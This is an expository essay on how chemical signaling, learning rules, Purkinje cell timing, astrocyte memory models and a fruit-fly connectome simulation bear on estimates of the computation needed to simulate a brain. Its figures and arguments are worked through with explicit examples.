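A protein circuit can hold a memory after its input ends. In *Emergent Properties of Networks of Biological Signaling Pathways*, Bhalla and Iyengar (1999) built computer models of signaling networks from experimentally measured constants. Some networks contained positive feedback, in which a molecule's activity leads to more of that activity. This could give a network two stable states, with a definite threshold for moving between them. Bhalla and Iyengar suggested that cells might store learned information this way.

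A single equation can show the effect. Let *A* be the activity of an enzyme that promotes its own activation, updated once per minute:

New *A* = input + 10*A*² ÷ (16 + *A*²)

The numbers are illustrative. The second term is the feedback, which is weak when *A* is small, grows steeply and then levels off. Without input, *A* stays constant only at 0, 2 and 8. At 8, for example, the feedback is 640 ÷ 80, which is again 8. But 2 is unstable, because a slightly lower value falls toward 0 and a slightly higher one rises toward 8.

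The table shows what happens when *A* starts at 0 and receives an input during the first minute only.

| Minute | *A* after an input of 1.5 | *A* after an input of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

The weaker pulse has no lasting effect. The stronger one lifts *A* above 2, and the feedback then keeps the enzyme on until something pushes *A* back below 2, such as a burst of phosphatase activity. In a real synapse, random fluctuations could also flip the switch, so a memory that lasts for years probably needs several linked switches or a change in the synapse's structure.

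Each update takes about five operations, so updating the switch once per minute would add almost nothing to the computation needed to simulate a synapse. Updating a similar equation every millisecond would take 5,000 FLOP/s, whereas the synapse-counting estimate is at most 100 FLOP/s for a typical synapse. The computation needed to simulate the chemistry therefore depends heavily on how often its variables need updating.

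### From a pulse of calcium to new proteins

The best-studied example of chemistry changing a synapse is long-term potentiation (LTP) in the hippocampus. It begins with NMDA receptors, which work like an AND gate. They let calcium into the receiving neuron only if glutamate has bound to them and the neuron's voltage is already raised. The higher voltage expels a magnesium ion that otherwise blocks the receptor's channel.

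Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, which are small bumps on a dendrite. Calcium that enters a spine activates CaMKII, a kinase that adds phosphate to many proteins, including itself. CaMKII's activity depends on the frequency, size and number of calcium pulses. It helps bring more AMPA receptors to the synapse, which makes the synapse stronger. For the change to last more than a few hours, the neuron usually has to make new proteins, and signals that reach the nucleus switch on genes such as *Fos*.

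| Step | Approximate timescale |
|---|---|
| NMDA receptors open | Milliseconds |
| Calcium rises and falls in the spine | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds |
| CaMKII becomes active, then inactive | Seconds to about a minute |
| The synapse gains AMPA receptors | Minutes |
| The neuron makes new proteins | Tens of minutes to hours |
| Changes in gene activity take effect | Minutes to begin, hours or longer in full |

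In 2009, Seok-Jin Lee, Ryohei Yasuda and colleagues measured CaMKII activity in single spines during LTP and found that it lasted only about a minute. This conflicts with Bray's description of CaMKII as permanently active once it carries enough phosphate, which would have made it a natural memory switch. The synapse stays stronger for much longer than a minute, so something other than CaMKII activity must maintain the change.

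Changes in gene activity can matter long after the synapse first changes. In 2025, Andrea Terceros, Priya Rajasethupathy and colleagues reported that mice needed different gene regulators at different stages to keep a memory for weeks. Camta1 and Tcf4 acted in the thalamus, and Ash1l in part of the cortex. The mice didn't need these regulators to form the memory. Viswan and Bhalla (2023) write in *Understanding molecular signaling cascades in neural disease using multi-resolution models* that events in signaling cascades can last from milliseconds to, potentially, a lifetime.

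In his report for Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith expects many of these steps to take little compute to simulate, partly because they are slow. He cites a study of adult mice in which only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines appeared or disappeared over two weeks. But he warns that a rare change may depend on variables that need frequent updates. For example, a synapse might strengthen only once a day, but a simulation might have to track its calcium every few milliseconds to determine when that happens.

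### What different learning rules have to store

A learning rule describes when and how a synapse changes, but not every molecule involved. The table compares four kinds of rule by what a simulation would have to store and when it would have to update the stored values.

| Rule | Stored at each synapse | What triggers a change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | A weight, often with a brief record of recent spikes | Spikes in the sending and receiving neurons |
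| Gated by a neuromodulator | A weight and a temporary tag | A neuromodulator arriving while the tag lasts |
| Several hidden variables | A weight and a set of slower variables | Spikes, then gradual exchange among the variables |
| Behavioral timescale | A weight and a tag lasting seconds | A long, large voltage change in the receiving neuron |

A learning rule gated by a neuromodulator lets an animal learn from a delayed reward. Suppose a synapse gets a tag of 1 when both of its neurons fire, and the tag halves every second. If dopamine arrives two seconds later, the tag has fallen to 0.25, so the weight changes by a quarter of the maximum. A simulation can store when it set the tag and calculate the tag's value when dopamine arrives, without updating it in between. It would still have to update every tagged synapse that the dopamine reaches.

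Rules with hidden variables address a different problem, which is that a synapse with only a few possible strengths either overwrites old memories quickly or, if it rarely changes, learns slowly. Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli argued in 2013 that models should therefore treat a synapse as a system with many internal states. Benna and Fusi's 2016 model resembles a row of beakers joined by tubes, in which the level in the first beaker is the synapse's weight. Each experience adds or removes liquid, which flows slowly between the first beaker and larger ones farther along. The larger beakers therefore preserve older changes after the level in the first has changed again.

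Extra variables increase the memory a simulation needs more than the computation. If each variable needs updating a quarter as often as the one before it, the total number of updates is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 and so on times the number for the first variable, which is always less than 4/3 of that number. Actual programs may be less efficient. Carlsmith cites a 2018 study by Christos Kaplanis and colleagues, who added 30 variables to each synapse of an artificial network and found that the network took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

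In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described plasticity that works over seconds. They recorded from neurons in the CA1 region of the hippocampus while mice ran on a treadmill. Some of these neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular location. A neuron could become a place cell for a location after one or a few plateau potentials there (large rises in voltage that last much longer than a spike). Inputs active up to a few seconds before or after the plateau became stronger, although many of them couldn't have helped cause it. A standard Hebbian rule, with a window of tens of milliseconds, would not strengthen most of these inputs.

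In 2024, Anant Jain, Yasuda and colleagues looked for the molecules behind this rule. They activated a single spine and, after a delay, the whole neuron. They detected no CaMKII activation during this pairing, but it occurred 10 to 100 seconds later, at unpredictable times and across a stretch of dendrite. Blocking CaMKII about 24 seconds after the pairing reduced the strengthening. Because the activity wasn't limited to the paired spine, something else presumably marks which synapses should change. A simulation could represent this with one tag per synapse and an occasional random event for each stretch of dendrite.

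Under all four rules, synapses store what the animal learns. Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might also be optimizing its ion channels, which greatly outnumber synapses. Adjusting every channel separately could take far more computation. If a neuron instead adjusted all the channels of one type in a region together, it would need little extra computation.

### Purkinje cells that learn an interval

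The strongest evidence that a single neuron can store something other than synaptic weights comes from Purkinje cells in the cerebellum. The experiments are based on eyeblink conditioning, in which an animal repeatedly hears a tone, then feels a puff of air on its eye, and learns to blink just before the puff is due. According to *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning*, animals can learn intervals from 100 milliseconds to seconds.

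Purkinje cells usually fire 50 to 100 times per second and inhibit the neurons that would trigger a blink. After training, they pause at the right moment and the animal blinks. In the traditional explanation, the timing comes from the granule cells, which supply the Purkinje cells' input. The tone makes different granule cells fire at different delays, and the cerebellum learns by weakening the synapses that were active shortly before the puff. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* (2026) describes how inhibition and differences between synapses could spread out these delays.

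Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tried to remove that source of timing. In ferrets, they replaced the tone with a regular train of electrical pulses to the parallel fibers, the axons that carry granule cells' signals to Purkinje cells. They replaced the air puff with pulses to the climbing fibers, which normally signal the puff. The two signals started 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds apart.

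The regular train gave no indication of when the interval would end, yet the Purkinje cells learned to pause at the right time. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* reports that their firing was lowest about 75 milliseconds before the climbing-fiber signal was due, whatever the interval. That would put the low point 75 milliseconds after the start of the train for the shortest interval and 225 milliseconds after it for the longest. The cells kept this timing when Johansson and colleagues blocked signals from nearby inhibitory neurons, so the researchers concluded that the timing mechanism was inside the Purkinje cell.

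*Absence of Parallel Fibre to Purkinje Cell LTD During Eyeblink Conditioning* (2018) used a similar procedure in 12 ferrets and found no weakening of the parallel-fiber synapses. Blocking mGluR7, a type of glutamate receptor, disrupted the timing. *Kir3 channel blockade in the cerebellar cortex* (2020) reports that blocking a type of potassium channel suppressed the learned pause. These results suggest that glutamate starts a chemical process that opens potassium channels and briefly stops the cell from firing.

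Nobody has found the molecule that stores the learned time interval. One hypothesis is that training selects proteins whose reactions take the right amount of time. *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell* (2020) and *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (2021) propose possible biochemical mechanisms. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022) treats the cell as holding a memory of the duration itself.

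The timing may instead have come from outside the cell. Pulses applied to parallel fibers can also travel backward to the granule cells and excite other neurons, so the input that reached the Purkinje cell may have been less regular than the pulses. The drug that blocked inhibition makes this less likely but may not have stopped every such effect. Even if the timing did come from inside the cell, the experiment shows what Purkinje cells can do with artificially regular input. In a normal animal, the granule cells' varied delays might still supply some or most of the timing.

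The evidence also comes from a small field. In *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*, Gornov, Moulin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 animal studies and concluded that no single mechanism explains how Purkinje cells contribute to this learning. Only three of the studies both altered Purkinje cells' function and measured the cells directly. The direct measurements most often used ferrets, while all the genetic experiments used mice. The reviewers, who include Johansson himself, warn that results from a few specialized laboratories may reflect shared methods and expectations.

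If the theory is right, a simulation that adjusted only synaptic weights would also need a timer. The simplest version would store one interval per cell. A more demanding version would give a separate timer to each of the roughly 200,000 parallel-fiber inputs that a Purkinje cell receives. Updating all the timers every millisecond would take 200 million operations per second, or 200 times the most that Carlsmith allows for a neuron's firing. But a simulation could schedule the pause when the input arrives and do nothing more until the pause is due. The finding would change how neuroscientists think about memory much more than it would change the amount of computation a simulation needs.

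### RNA injected into sea slugs

A more radical claim is that RNA, the molecule that cells copy from their genes, can carry a memory from one animal to another. Alexis Bédécarrats, David Glanzman and colleagues tested this in 2018 with the sea slug *Aplysia*. They repeatedly shocked the tails of some animals, which made them withdraw their siphons for much longer when touched. The team then extracted RNA from the nervous systems of shocked and unshocked animals and injected it into others that had never been shocked.

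A day later, the seven slugs given RNA from shocked animals withdrew their siphons for an average of about 40 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for the seven given RNA from unshocked animals. The effect disappeared when the researchers blocked DNA methylation, a chemical change that helps control which genes a cell uses. RNA from shocked animals also made sensory neurons, but not motor neurons, more excitable in a dish.

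These results are evidence that something in the RNA can change a reflex. But a longer reflex is a very simple kind of memory, and it doesn't show that the slug associates the shock with a particular place or signal. Tomás Ryan, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that the extract might contain something that flips a basic behavioral switch. A hormone could also make an animal more responsive without carrying a record of what happened. The groups were small, and the researchers didn't identify which RNA molecules were responsible.

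A better test would train two groups of slugs to respond to different signals and see whether each group's RNA transferred the matching response. If it did, RNA would probably add more to the brain's storage than to its computing power, since changes in gene activity take minutes or longer. The passage-of-time paper cites earlier *Aplysia* research in which long-term memory didn't always need lasting changes in synaptic strength. This supports looking for memory outside synapses, though not necessarily in RNA.

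### A million chemical computations per second

Upinder Bhalla, who built the 1999 network models with Iyengar, suggested in 2014 that chemical computation in a neuron amounts to about 1e6 "computations per second". The figure covers signaling reactions inside the cell, not spikes. Carlsmith cites it in a note in his report for Coefficient Giving but doesn't say what counts as one computation, so the figure can't be converted directly into FLOP/s.

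For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, the figure works out to 100 computations per synapse per second. Each synapse could, for example, have 100 reactions that each need updating once per second. If each update took five operations, as in the switch example, the neuron would need 5 million FLOP/s, five times the 1 million FLOP/s that Carlsmith allows for a neuron's firing at the high end. If each update took one operation, the two amounts would be equal, and each would come to 1e17 FLOP/s across 1e11 neurons.

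Counting individual molecules would give a far larger estimate. Bray notes that when light changes a single rhodopsin molecule in the eye, it can lead to the breakdown of 100,000 molecules of another chemical. A simulation that needs only that chemical's concentration can store one number instead of tracking each molecule. Simulations that follow molecules through space can require trillions of calculations, but that count reflects the simulation method, and a simpler model might reproduce the effect on the neuron just as well.

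### Whether simple outputs limit the chemistry

A bottleneck argument is one reason to think that estimates of the brain's computation need no large separate allowance for chemistry inside the cell. The reactions can affect the rest of the brain only by changing the signals the cell sends. If thousands of reactions end up doubling one synaptic weight, a simulation only has to double that weight at the right time.

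A similar argument applies to the whole neuron. If a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second with timing precise to the millisecond, Carlsmith calculates that it receives about 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. He considers a case in which it sends out only about 10 bits per second. Several experts he consulted thought that limits like these suggested a fairly simple relationship between a neuron's input and its output. Carlsmith thinks this may well be a good argument, but he isn't sure exactly how it works.

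The reply is that a simple output can require a difficult calculation. RSA-240 is the product of two primes and is about 800 bits long. Even at the lower rate above, a neuron receives that many bits in less than a tenth of a second, but finding the two primes took about 900 years of processor time. Knowing the sizes of the input and output therefore isn't enough to put a limit on the computation between them.

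One study suggests that a neuron's output may be hard to predict. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to reproduce the voltage and spikes of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which by Carlsmith's estimate takes about 2e10 FLOP/s. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. However, a smaller network might also reproduce the full model, and the brain may not need every spike at exactly the right moment.

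Learning could also require much more computation than its output suggests. Second-order gradient methods, which some engineers use to train artificial networks, account for how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. They still produce one adjustment per weight, but the computation for each learning step grows much faster than the number of synapses. Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses such a method, or propose how cells could carry it out.

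The bottleneck argument therefore also needs a limit on how much computation the reactions can do, which Bhalla's figure could provide. Factoring RSA-240 took roughly 6e19 processor cycles, so a neuron whose chemistry performed a million comparable steps per second would need almost two million years to do the same. A neuron's chemistry may do more computation than its output suggests, but the speed of its reactions still limits the total. If Bhalla's figure is roughly right, and each of his computations takes only a few FLOP to reproduce, simulating the chemistry inside the cell would take at most a few times as much computation as the most detailed firing model in Carlsmith's range.

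## Mathematical models in which astrocytes compute

An astrocyte touches the synapses of many neurons, so unlike the chemistry inside a single neuron, it could combine signals from cells that aren't directly connected. Several mathematical models show how a network could use such combinations to recall memories or select relevant information, though real astrocytes may not work this way.

The idea that astrocytes store information predates these models. Caudle (2006), in *Memory in astrocytes*, compared the ion channels in an astrocyte's membrane to cellular automata, grids of units that switch state depending on their neighbors' states. In the automata that behaved most like ion channels, the time that information lasted grew exponentially with the number of units. The newer models start from a theory of how networks of neurons recall memories.

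### Recall in a Hopfield network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that can recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Each neuron has a value *s* of +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of these values across the whole network. A Hebbian rule sets the weight between each pair of neurons:

*w*ᵢⱼ = sum over stored patterns of (value of neuron *i* × value of neuron *j*)

The network also has an "energy", which is a score rather than physical energy. It is low when the neurons' values fit the weights:

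Energy = −(sum over pairs of *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ)

Suppose three neurons store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1). The weights are *w*₁₂ = 1, *w*₁₃ = −1 and *w*₂₃ = −1, and the stored pattern has an energy of −3. A damaged copy, (+1, −1, −1), has an energy of +1. Neuron 2 now receives +1 from neuron 1 and +1 from neuron 3 (−1 × −1). Because the total is positive, neuron 2 switches to +1, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −3. If neurons update one at a time, no switch raises the energy, so the network eventually reaches a state whose energy no single switch can lower, and recall succeeds if that state is the right memory.

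A Hopfield network can store about 0.14 random patterns per neuron, as Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in 1985. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore store about 140.

Interference between stored patterns limits how many the network can hold. Each stored pattern pushes a neuron toward its value in that pattern. The strength of the push equals the pattern's overlap with the network's current state, which is the number of neurons that match minus the number that don't. If the network of 1,000 neurons is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern's overlap is 1,000. An unrelated pattern typically has an overlap of about 32, positive or negative, and the pushes from 140 such patterns partly cancel, leaving a total of around 370. With many more patterns, their combined push too often outweighs the correct one, and each error causes others.

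### Letting four neurons interact

In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield raised this limit with networks called dense associative memories. One version uses the fourth power of each overlap:

Energy = −¼ × sum over patterns of (overlap)⁴

The push from each pattern is then the cube of its overlap. In the example, the right pattern pushes with a strength of a billion and a typical wrong one with about 32,000, so it takes millions of wrong patterns to outweigh the right one. In theory, capacity grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

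Multiplying out the fourth power gives products of four neurons' values, so the input to each neuron depends on products of three others' values. An ordinary synapse multiplies the activity of one sending neuron by a weight, but not by the current activity of two other neurons. Krotov and Hopfield showed in 2021 that additional neurons could produce these interactions using ordinary synapses, but the number of memories then grows only in proportion to the total number of neurons.

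### How an astrocyte could link distant synapses

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, propose that an astrocyte supplies the missing products. Their model has *N* neurons, a synapse for every pair, and an astrocyte process around every synapse. Three equations describe how these change:

τₙ d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −λ*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *g*ᵢⱼφⱼ

τₛ d*s*ᵢⱼ/d*t* = −α*s*ᵢⱼ + φᵢφⱼ + ψᵢⱼ

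τₚ d*p*ᵢⱼ/d*t* = −γ*p*ᵢⱼ + Σₖₗ *T*ᵢⱼₖₗψₖₗ + *g*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is a neuron's voltage and φᵢ is its firing rate. The variable *s*ᵢⱼ is the state of a synapse, and *g*ᵢⱼ is the resulting strength. The variable *p*ᵢⱼ is the calcium level in the process around that synapse, and ψᵢⱼ is the signal the process sends. Each τ sets how slowly a variable changes, and λ, α and γ are leaks that pull the variables back toward zero. *T*ᵢⱼₖₗ is the coupling strength between two processes, for example through the movement of calcium.

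To find where the network can come to rest, the researchers set the changes to zero and, for simplicity, ignore the leaks in the synapses and processes. The second equation then gives ψᵢⱼ = −φᵢφⱼ. Putting this into the third gives the strength of each synapse:

*g*ᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ *T*ᵢⱼₖₗφₖφₗ

Putting that into the first, with λ = 1, gives

τₙ d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + Σⱼₖₗ *T*ᵢⱼₖₗφⱼφₖφₗ

Each neuron's input now contains products of three other neurons' firing rates, as a dense memory requires. Suppose the process around the synapse from neuron 2 to neuron 1 has a positive coupling to the process around the synapse between neurons 3 and 4. Neuron 2 then pushes neuron 1 toward neuron 2's value when neurons 3 and 4 have the same sign, and the other way when they have opposite signs. Real synapses don't normally switch between exciting and inhibiting like this, so one can't take the model's signs literally.

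The network stores its memories in the couplings, using a four-neuron version of Hopfield's rule:

*T*ᵢⱼₖₗ = sum over stored patterns of (value of *i* × value of *j* × value of *k* × value of *l*)

The leaks matter more than the derivation suggests, because a synapse and its astrocyte process strengthen each other in these equations, and without leaks a small disturbance would grow instead of fading. Adding leaks lets the network settle but also moves its resting points, so the simple formula is only approximate for a stable network.

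### More memories, but far more couplings

The model can store on the order of *N*³ memories. Kozachkov and colleagues count neurons, synapses and processes as its computing units, so a large network has about *N*² units. The number of memories per unit therefore grows in proportion to *N*, whereas it stays constant in Krotov and Hopfield's version with extra neurons.

This comparison leaves out the couplings. Storing *K* memories of *N* bits each takes roughly *KN* adjustable numbers. If each process has *r* couplings, the network has *rN*² of these numbers, so it can store about *rN* memories. Storing *N*³ memories requires coupling every process to every other. An ordinary Hopfield network stores around *N*² bits in *N*² weights, and the fully coupled astrocyte network stores around *N*⁴ bits in *N*⁴ couplings, so the astrocyte network stores no more per adjustable number. Its advantage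 depends on whether an astrocyte can fit an enormous number of separately adjustable couplings into a small space.

| Part of the model | Growth with *N* | Number when *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | *N* | 1,000 |
| Synapses | *N*² | 1 million |
| Astrocyte processes | *N*² | 1 million |
| Couplings, 10 per process | 10*N*² | 10 million |
| Couplings, all processes to all others | *N*⁴ | 1 trillion |

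The couplings between all processes grow fastest. Doubling the number of neurons gives four times as many synapses and 16 times as many couplings. At one multiplication and one addition per coupling, each update of the 1,000-neuron network takes about 2 trillion operations, only a few million of them for the synapses.

Estimates of the number of synapses per human astrocyte start at about 270,000. If each of the astrocyte's processes were coupled to all the others and a simulation updated the couplings ten times per second, they would take about 5 million FLOP/s per synapse, compared with at most 100 for a typical synapse in Carlsmith's estimate. With ten couplings per process, they would take 200 FLOP/s per synapse. The compute needed to simulate the astrocyte therefore depends mostly on how many couplings each process has, which nobody has measured.

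A simulation can sometimes avoid the couplings by calculating each stored pattern's overlap, cubing it and adding up the pushes. This takes about 4*KN* operations and gives each neuron the same input as the simplified equation. With *K* = 25 memories and *N* = 768 neurons, that is about 77,000 operations per update, compared with roughly 700 billion for the full set of couplings. The saving disappears near the network's theoretical capacity, because *K* is then so large.

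### Recalling images

In the preprint *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023) demonstrated their network with 25 memories and 768 neurons. They compressed small color photographs into patterns of 768 bits. When they started the network near a stored pattern, it settled on the correct one in each of the four cases they show.

This confirms that the equations can recall memories but doesn't test the claimed capacity. An ordinary Hopfield network of 768 neurons could hold about 107 random patterns. The number would be lower for photographs, because they resemble one another, but the researchers didn't run an ordinary network for comparison.

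In a second simulation, the researchers covered about 40% of each picture and trained a network of 12,288 neurons to fill in the covered part. Coupling every astrocyte process to every other would have required about 2e16 couplings. To reduce this number, they assumed that all the processes on synapses from the same sending neuron had the same calcium level. This left about 151 million couplings, roughly as many as the network's synapses. The network learned to restore the pictures without the symmetric couplings that the mathematical proof requires, which is useful because real cells are unlikely to be so regular. But like the first simulation, this one wasn't compared with a network without astrocytes, so it doesn't show how much the astrocyte helped.

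### Whether calcium could carry these signals

The model's anatomy is its weakest part. An astrocyte with 270,000 processes would need around 70 billion couplings to connect every process to every other, and storing memories would require adjusting each coupling separately. Kozachkov and colleagues say that experiments must determine whether such detailed communication is possible inside one cell. They also suggest coupling only nearby processes, which is more realistic but makes *r* small and removes much of the extra capacity.

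Ordinary diffusion would also have trouble producing the right couplings. For random patterns, about half the values of *T* are negative, so more calcium in one process must reduce the calcium in another, whereas diffusion would increase it. The researchers allow for more complicated transport and for other molecules, such as protein kinase A, but don't specify a mechanism that could set each coupling to the required value.

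Timing is another difficulty. The derivation treats synapses and astrocytes as much faster than neurons, a choice the researchers call "unbiological". As they point out, the speeds don't affect where the resting points are, but they do affect how long the network takes to settle and which resting point it reaches. A calcium wave takes about four seconds to cross an astrocyte at the speed Oberheim's team measured in human tissue. If recall depended on signals between distant processes, it would take at least that long, but people often recognize a face in under a second. The model might suit slower kinds of recall.

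### Astrocytes as part of an attention mechanism

An earlier model requires much less of the astrocyte. In *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023) propose that neurons and astrocytes could together perform the central operation of a transformer, the type of artificial network behind most current language models.

This operation, called attention, combines information from all the words in a text. Each word has a key and a value, which are lists of numbers, and the word the network is processing also has a query. The better a word's key matches the query, the more its value counts:

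Weight of word *i* = exp(key *i* · query) ÷ sum over all words of exp(key · query)

If three words have match scores of 6, 3 and 1 after the exponential step, the astrocyte in the model supplies their total, 10, and dividing each score by that total gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The network first reads the words one at a time. Hebbian changes at its synapses store the keys and values together, while the links from neurons to the astrocyte add up the activity that all the keys produce. When a query arrives, these links make the astrocyte's calcium proportional to the total match score. The astrocyte then weakens all its synapses by that factor, which divides the output by the total score.

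To test this, the researchers copied weights from the first block of ALBERT, a small language model, and from a transformer that processes images. They compared the simulated astrocyte's calcium with the exact totals in the original networks, using 1,000 or 100,000 neurons in the middle layer. With enough neurons, the two agreed closely. The transformer was the baseline, so the best possible result was a match, and the researchers reported no improvement in performance.

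The astrocyte adds little computation when the network runs because all its processes share one calcium value. If the middle layer has *m* neurons and the output layer has 100, the synapses between them take 100*m* multiplications and the astrocyte's total takes *m*, or 1% as many.

Kozachkov and colleagues also show that the network can work without an astrocyte if an inhibitory neuron does the division. They prefer the astrocyte partly because researchers dispute whether such inhibition can divide a neuron's input. They argue too that the astrocyte's slowness would help it hold information about earlier words. But the links from neurons to the astrocyte would have to change with every word, and people speak two or three words per second. When the paper appeared, nobody had observed such changes in less than a second, though Kozachkov and colleagues say that imaging methods may have been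 too slow to detect them.

### Favoring one memory during recall

The division in the attention model affects all of an astrocyte's synapses equally. In *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics*, Vivet and Arenas (2026) instead give each stored pattern in a Hopfield network its own gain, which they interpret as the effect of astrocytes. A pattern's gain increases as it overlaps more with the network's state, leaving less for the other patterns because the gains always add up to 1. When the network settles, the gains follow the same kind of formula as attention weights.

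The researchers compared their network with an ordinary Hopfield network and with the 2025 astrocyte model. All three had 20 neurons and stored between 2 and 200 random patterns, and each test began with a pattern in which some values were wrong. The new network made fewer errors on average across the whole range, and its advantage was largest when it stored many patterns. The paper shows the results as color maps and doesn't give a single number for the improvement.

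The ordinary network was at a large disadvantage. At 0.14 patterns per neuron, 20 neurons can hold about three patterns, so almost every test exceeded its limit. The new network also has to store each pattern separately to adjust its gain. With 200 patterns it stores 4,000 values, while the ordinary network has only 190 different weights. A harder baseline would be a program that compares the damaged pattern with each stored one and picks the closest.

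It is also unclear how an astrocyte could adjust one memory at a time, because every pattern in a Hopfield network uses every synapse, and strengthening one synapse changes its contribution to all the memories. Vivet and Arenas say that a gain summarizes several biological processes. Each update of the network takes about 4*KN* operations, and the gains account for only a small part of this.

Their simulations also add to the doubts about timing. When the neurons were very fast compared with the gains, the network settled on a wrong memory before the gains could help. When the gains were very slow, the network also made more errors, which the researchers attribute to ending the simulation too early. But only the ratio of the two speeds affects which state this network settles into, so very slow gains should eventually lead to the same wrong memories as very fast neurons. Real astrocytes usually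 respond at least ten times more slowly than neurons.

### Learning algorithms based on astrocytes

O'Neill, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocyte Biocomputing*, argue that properties of astrocytes can improve artificial networks. One of their examples is a training algorithm called δ-MGD. A network can learn by making small random changes to its weights and keeping those that reduce its errors, but this is slow because most random changes don't help much. In δ-MGD, a second network, representing the astrocytes, suggests better changes. It estimates one number per neuron, and the change to try at each synapse is this number multiplied by the sending neuron's activity.

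The researchers used a version of this method to train an image-recognition network with 550,000 parameters. Its accuracy approached that of a network trained with backpropagation, the standard method, and it learned faster when the astrocyte network updated its suggestions more often. However, the simulation calculated those suggestions using backpropagation, which the algorithm is supposed to replace. It therefore shows that good suggestions speed up learning, but not that astrocytes could produce them.

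The other example is rhythmic sharing, in which the strengths of a network's connections rise and fall in cycles. *Rhythmic sharing* (Kang and Losert, 2025) reports that changes in how these cycles line up let a network adapt to new conditions. O'Neill and colleagues say that a network using this method can remember several patterns of change over time, whereas an ordinary network of the same general type blends them together. They also report scores, from 0 to 1, for how well programs detected abnormal events with and without the method. The scores reward finding real events without raising false alarms.

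| Data | Without rhythmic sharing | With rhythmic sharing | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft engines | 0.676 | 0.831 | 0.956 |
| Water treatment | 0.792 | 0.871 | 0.811 |
| Water distribution | 0.318 | 0.694 | 0.377 |

The method improved the scores on all three datasets, but an earlier program still did better on the engine data. These gains are weak evidence about the brain, because Kang and Losert originally attributed the rhythms to "neural cells" without singling out astrocytes, and an engineer could add the same cycles to a network without thinking of astrocytes. Some of the researchers may also benefit financially, since the paper discloses a pending patent application and one author's company, Astrocomputing.AI.

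### Predictions that experiments could test

None of these papers tests its model's predictions in living tissue. The associative memory model predicts that recall will get much worse if calcium can't move between an astrocyte's processes. Existing tools don't block this movement alone, because CalEx and iβARK weaken the calcium signals themselves. A mouse that forgot after such a treatment might have lost the couplings between processes, or its astrocytes might have stopped releasing something that neurons need.

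The paper on the attention model proposes testing it by training an animal and a transformer on the same memory task and comparing activity in the animal's hippocampus with that in the transformer. If silencing the animal's astrocytes didn't change how similar the two were, that would count against the model. According to the paper, researchers can't yet silence astrocytes selectively and reversibly enough for this test.

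The review *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* links the associative memory model to Williamson's finding that certain astrocytes take part in recall. But that experiment didn't measure signals between the processes of a single astrocyte, so it can't distinguish this model from others in which astrocytes affect recall. The imaging that Savtchouk and Volterra describe is more relevant. Most of the calcium events it showed were local and independent, which fits poorly with both the attention model and the full associative memory model. The first needs neighboring processes to settle quickly on a shared calcium level, and the second needs distant processes to influence each other.

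## Brain simulations and artificial networks that leave these signals out

The astrocyte models add a signal to a network to show what that signal could do. Other researchers have modeled real nervous systems without astrocytes or neuromodulators, which shows how much behavior a model can reproduce without them. The animal may still use the missing signals, and the model may fail when conditions change.

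### A fly brain made of simple neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fruit fly's brain. They took the connections from a connectome and used each neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Every neuron follows the same equation:

τ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*

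Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting value, −52 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds and *g* is the input from synapses. When a sending neuron fires, *g* changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, then fades over about 5 milliseconds. The receiving neuron fires if its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Because *g* fades faster than the voltage can follow, a single synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron therefore fires only if it receives signals from about 160 excitatory synapses at the same moment.

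The model has no gap junctions, neuropeptides or internal states such as hunger, and its neurons never fire without input. The researchers tested it mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis (its mouthpart), and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. They activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model, and used light to do the same in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and ten of them did make flies lift the segment. Four of the 95 types that the model predicted would have no effect also made flies lift it.

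The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. Predicting no effect for every type would have been right about 92, so it is more impressive that the model identified ten of the 14 types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions the team tested, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

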